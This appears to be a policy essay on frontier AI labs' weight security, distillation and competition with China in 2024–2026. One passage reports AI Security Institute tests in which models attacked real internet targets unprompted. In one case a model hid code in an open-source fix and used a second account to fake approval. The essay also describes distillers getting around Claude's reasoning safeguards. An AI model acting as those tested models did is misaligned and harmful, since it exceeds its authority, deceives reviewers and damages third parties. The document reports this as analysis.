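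The second project deals with sabotage more than theft. Its prototype checks whether a working system's outputs come from a specific set of weights, which could expose an attacker who had secretly swapped or altered the model. Anthropic now attaches digital signatures to all its internal model traffic. The signatures have already revealed one rare, harmless fault.

The schedule may be a bigger problem than the engineering.

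| Anthropic's forecast or goal | Date |
|---|---|
| AI that could automate the work of top research teams | Plausible as soon as early 2027 |
| Central records of all critical AI development, analyzed by AI | January 1, 2027 |
| Major hardening of internal systems | July 1, 2027 |
| Isolated networks as a practical option | Doubtful within one to two years of May 2026 |

Given these dates, the kind of model for which Anthropic recommends SL4 could exist months before the company finishes its hardening work, and it aims to complete only a "strong majority" of the improvements on its list by then. In October it added the physical security of data centers to the list because it is building its own. Owning data centers should make Anthropic less dependent on cloud companies' staff, but it will have to guard them.

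### Attackers with AI

AI was meanwhile making attacks easier. Anthropic accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of manipulating its Claude Code tool in September 2025 to attack about 30 targets and said the group had breached several, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI, 100+ companies warn of coming surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*. A year later, Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) described the same method among every class of attacker the company had investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of the tooling.

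Some models have attacked real targets without instructions to do so. In late July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times on several models. It deliberately gave them internet access and turned off some of the usual safeguards. In ten runs a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document of that name. In the most serious case, a model tried to slip hidden code into an open-source project inside a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to fake approval of the change. Labs also rely on two-person approval, and a lab that ties each approval to a verified employee is harder to fool than a public software project. But labs also use open-source software, and the code they import may come from such projects.

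On December 4, 2026, the New York Times reported that US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI tool called Artex to breach several government agencies. The targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to a Reuters story in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Beijing routinely denies such accusations. If the officials are right, the case gives reason to doubt that government agencies can bring a lab up to a security standard they struggle to meet themselves.

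RAND described its attackers by the people, time and money they needed in 2024. If AI can do part of the specialists' work, an operation that once took 100 experts may take far fewer, and a lab whose defences stay the same will slip down RAND's scale. Some defences should hold up better than others. AI may find new software flaws quickly, but it can't speed up the theft of a terabyte through a physical cap on outgoing data unless it can disable the cap. Defenders can also use the strongest models first. Anthropic held Claude Mythos 5 back from general release because of its hacking ability and started Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure critical software.

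### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stood in December 2026

In its Risk Report of August 14, 2026, Anthropic said that its ASL-3 protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who string together novel zero-days. It said that no frontier developer, itself included, was secured against either (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*). The admission about its own defences is strong evidence, because Anthropic had no reason to understate them. Its claim about the other labs is weaker evidence, because Anthropic sees much less of their security and benefits if readers think nobody is doing better.

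Anthropic listed ten controls, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access to the weights, a list of permitted programs and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. It redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. It also expects protecting the weights to get harder, because new computing capacity comes from providers with uneven security and models are improving faster than defences. By verifying customers and blocking distillation, Anthropic also makes the weights themselves more tempting to steal.

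In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use Anthropic's models but did not give them the weights. They could use Mythos Preview, one of the most capable, for about two weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic learned of the breach from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. It could not have contained the breach if the contractors had copied the weights.

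On December 4 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two unnamed people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, summarizes the same report as placing both below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied the two companies' security, told the Financial Times that neither fully reached SL3.

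Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its systems. It added that it limits what it publishes about its security so as not to help attackers, AsiaOne reports. This is a reasonable objection to the precision of the rating, although an outside reviewer can miss secret weaknesses as easily as secret controls. But Anthropic's own documents suggest a similar rating. RAND's SL3 should stop insiders with real access, whereas since May 2025 Anthropic's ASL-3 has not required protection against the most privileged insiders. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

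The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts the security of frontier AI companies at roughly SL3. There is less evidence about OpenAI. The 2026 breach of its internal code repository is consistent with a low rating but does not show how well the company protects its weights. The December reports gave no rating for Google DeepMind.

The labs have started to prepare for spies. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired from the CIA. In the same article, the chief executive of Strider, a private intelligence company, said that big technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the labs' spending on security did not match their warnings about risk. She thought they could do much more and that the government should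 require it.

Even with such a requirement, a lab that began work on SL4 in December 2026 would reach it in mid-2028 at the earliest, based on the estimate that Harris and Harris reported. That is more than a year after Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly automate top-level research. The labs may need less time because they have already done some of the work, but Anthropic's public goals include no date for reaching SL4.

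## Open-weight models, distillation and competition with China, 2024 to 2026

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, a letter of July 23, 2024, that closing AI models would not keep them from China. He wrote that America's adversaries are skilled at espionage, that a model small enough for a thumb drive is fairly easy to steal, and that few technology companies work in a way that would make theft harder. He thought a closed industry would leave a handful of big companies and hostile governments with the best models, while startups, universities and small businesses went without. The United States would also lose what he considered its main advantage, open and decentralized innovation. On the same day, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone could download.

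The reviews that placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3 in December 2026 support Zuckerberg's view of the labs' defenses. But even if China can steal a model, most other people who might misuse it cannot, and publishing the weights gives all of them access. Zuckerberg answered that governments and large institutions have more computing power and could use the same models to keep smaller bad actors in check. That is plausible for hacking, since defenders can use a model to find and fix security flaws.

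This argument is less convincing for biology. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defenses would take years even in the best case. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He did not want a ban on open-weight models, and he called the harmless ones a public good.

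Meta has wavered on whether to release its models openly. By 2025, Zuckerberg had begun to cite the risks of superintelligence as a reason to choose carefully what to open-source (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Over the following year, Meta released both open and closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). On August 10, 2026, it released Muse Glimmer, a family of open-weight models that run on a laptop, and said it planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg opposed restricting foreign open models and asked Washington to remove obstacles for American ones. By then, Chinese companies were publishing the strongest open-weight models, so American labs alone could no longer determine how capable freely available models would be.

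### How far ahead are the closed models?

A spy gains little by stealing a model if one of the same quality will soon be free. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this delay by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and the figure rises by a day every day until a better open model appears. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, so by this measure the gap was about as wide in late 2026 as when Zuckerberg wrote his letter.

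Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public test data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so comparisons that rely on them may make open models look better than they are.

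Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch AI's index of hacking ability to compare closed models with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested two other open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put them four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

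In the earlier worked example, strict security shortens the lead by 2.4 months and cuts the chance of theft from 80 to 30 percent. A three-month lead is too short to justify this, because the expected lead falls from 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months to 0.7 × (3 − 2.4) = 0.42 months. With a four-month lead, security raises the expected lead from 0.8 to 1.12 months. With a lead of six and a half months, roughly the cybersecurity gap, security raises it from 1.3 to about 2.9 months.

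One extra month is therefore enough to change the answer, and counting labs' private models could add that month. Raschka counted only public models and noted that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had a stronger model it did not intend to release. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, estimated that this model was about a month ahead on a general index. It was further ahead on a test of whether it could replace Anthropic's own researchers, scoring 62.8 percent against 50.3 percent for Mythos 5. A spy would want the private model most, so it counts toward the lead that security protects. Chinese labs may also hold back models, which would shrink the real gap.

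The break-even lead also depends on the period. A 10 percent slowdown causes the 2.4-month delay over two years. Over one year the delay is 1.2 months, and the break-even lead falls to about 1.7 months. A three-month lead is then worth protecting, at least if a theft is just as likely within the shorter period.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can narrow the gap with a stronger model without stealing its weights, by training its own model on the stronger model's answers. This is called distillation. The most valuable answers include the reasoning the model writes out before it replies. Developers routinely distill their own models, as Meta did when it trained Muse Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark. The dispute is about companies that secretly distill a competitor's model, against its terms of use.

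Weight security does almost nothing to prevent distillation, because the lab is selling the answers used for it. A billion tokens of text take up only about four gigabytes. An output cap that would stretch the theft of a terabyte of weights to 116 days would let that much text through in about 11 hours.

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew. The firms allegedly disguised the origin of their requests by using resellers known as "transfer stations". The agencies called distillation the core of these firms' development strategy and advised American labs to subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers.

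The dates in part of the case against DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind, but these two American models cannot explain how good the original R1 was. DeepSeek's researchers had already answered a similar charge from OpenAI when the journal *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025. They said that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, though its underlying model had trained on web pages that contained some AI-written text.

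Anthropic's evidence is more detailed because the company can examine its own traffic. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic uncovers large-scale AI model theft operations*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported further campaigns by seven labs and gave totals for five of them. The daily averages below are totals divided by the number of days.

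| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic also described how Moonshot and DeepSeek got around its protections. Claude returns only a coded reference to its raw reasoning. The two companies saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the full text. By Anthropic's account, both also passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Anthropic gains commercially if governments act against these rivals, but its account is more credible because it is specific, and so easier to dispute than a general accusation.

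Distillation has not closed the gap between Chinese and American models. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, and K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. This fits Amodei's view that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not level with them. Anthropic saw no attempts to distill Mythos 5, which the public cannot use. Keeping a model private therefore seems to prevent distillation, but the lab gives up the income from selling it widely.

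Anthropic has also made the models it does sell harder to copy. Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that new methods cut the data distillers collect by around 90 to 99 percent. Even a 99 percent cut would have left Alibaba with about 1.5 million exchanges. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if it collects at least roughly 10,000 transcripts and they produce a real improvement in the copy. The remaining data may be less useful to a rival because Claude now summarizes its reasoning, but reducing the volume of data will not by itself stop a company of Alibaba's size.

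*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that successfully blocking distillation would make a model's weights more tempting to steal. A stolen copy would also be worse for the lab than a distilled one, because the thief would get all of the model's abilities. Leaving distillation open is still a poor answer, since the lab would accept a steady loss to avoid a possible one. A lab that blocks distillation should therefore strengthen its weight security at the same time.

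### Keeping dangerous models from spreading

Nonproliferation means keeping a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. SL3 is the first level on RAND's scale that contributes much to it. SL3 is meant to stop criminals and industrial spies. It should also stop most terrorist groups, because few could keep ten professional hackers at work for months, and states whose hackers are no more capable than such a team. The leading state intelligence services would still get in, and even at SL4, one of them could probably get in if it made a lab its top priority.

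SL3 would stop most of the possible thieves, but only SL5 would stop the most capable one. SL3 therefore does little for someone who mainly fears China, but someone more worried about terrorism should want every lab to reach it soon and may not think SL5 is worthwhile.

No security level helps once another developer publishes weights of similar ability. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that open models had already made it pointless to restrict access to the best hacking models. Later tests supported part of this. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying fixes that had not yet reached users. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that the previous version,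 GLM-5.2, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI.

A delay has value if defenders use it, so "moot" is too strong. With a six-month lead, software companies can run the stronger closed model on their own code before attackers have anything comparable. Biological defenses can't be built that quickly. If defenses against a new virus take years, six months of secrecy changes little unless governments also stop developers from publishing models that fail a safety test. Amodei accepted that such testing would have to include China and thought limited cooperation was possible because biological weapons also threaten China.

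A state that stole a model could also help it spread without publishing it. Releasing the stolen weights would expose the theft and give away the state's advantage. But the state could let a domestic company distill the model in private, without using accounts that the American lab could ban, and the company could then publish the distilled model. Anthropic has warned that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Protecting weights from states therefore also helps limit proliferation.

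### Chips limit what a thief can do

A country that steals a model still needs computing power to run it. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If both countries used the same share of their computing power to run copies of the same model as AI researchers, China's copies would be just as capable, but the United States could run about seven for every Chinese one.

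Weight security and export controls on chips support each other. Someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need the chips to train it, so poor security undermines the controls. The controls also limit how many copies the thief can run. Amodei makes a similar argument about distillation, which he says lets China partly evade the chip restrictions. He wants tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, as well as action against smuggling.

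Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reported that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. The company still planned to publish the weights so that other organizations could run the model on their own machines. A government with a stolen model cannot get around a shortage of computing capacity as freely, because running the model on other organizations' computers would risk discovery.

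Chip limits matter most for uses that need many copies of a model, such as automating a country's AI research. They offer much less protection against a hacking campaign or a single weapons project, which might need only a few.

### Would a protected lead be stable?

Supporters of strict security want a protected lead because it gives labs time to make powerful models safe. Most measured gaps are three to seven months, well short of the one or two years Aschenbrenner wanted for this. Security alone cannot lengthen them. Giving a lab much time for safety work would also require chip controls and protection against distillation.

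Others worry about how a rival would respond to a lead it could neither see nor steal. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (who has since joined Meta) describe deterrence by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence expects either to be dominated or to suffer when the rival loses control, so it has a strong reason to sabotage the project first.

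Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these threats explicit, build data centers far from cities and develop ways to inspect one another's projects. They also want labs to protect their weights, especially from terrorists and other rogue actors.

State-proof security fits this strategy badly. A government that cannot see inside a rival's lab may overestimate its progress. Strong cyber defenses also block the mildest forms of sabotage, so a government that would have corrupted a training run might have to choose between doing nothing and bombing the building. But a spy with enough access to watch a project may also be able to steal from it, which makes it dangerous to reassure a rival by keeping security weak.

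In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr doubted that MAIM would keep the peace and questioned its comparison with nuclear deterrence. In a nuclear standoff, neither side gains by striking first because each can retaliate after absorbing an attack. MAIM instead depends on a state's willingness to strike first, before its rival has finished building its AI system.

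That makes the timing hard to judge. A nuclear test is visible from abroad, but a training run that leads to superintelligence may look like any other. The threat to destroy a data center may not deter anyone, because an attack on a nuclear power's territory could start a war and may achieve only a delay if copies of the weights survive elsewhere.

If these doubts are justified, leaving labs open to sabotage would give up real protection for an unreliable deterrent. A frightened rival could still misjudge a secret project, but a lab could reduce that danger by publishing what its models can do, or by admitting inspectors who check how it uses its chips without seeing the weights.

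Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows for an agreement of this kind. It recommends roughly SL4 security for models that automate research, but only against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible, industry-wide safety regime. Parties inside the regime "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". If China and the United States both joined, their labs could focus their defenses on criminals and the states outside it, and some might not need SL5.

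The regime would have to bind governments as well as developers, because governments run the spy agencies. It would also need enough inspection for each side to believe the other was complying. Labs could not safely put off security until the regime was in place, because a state that can already take the weights has less reason to accept inspectors and limits.
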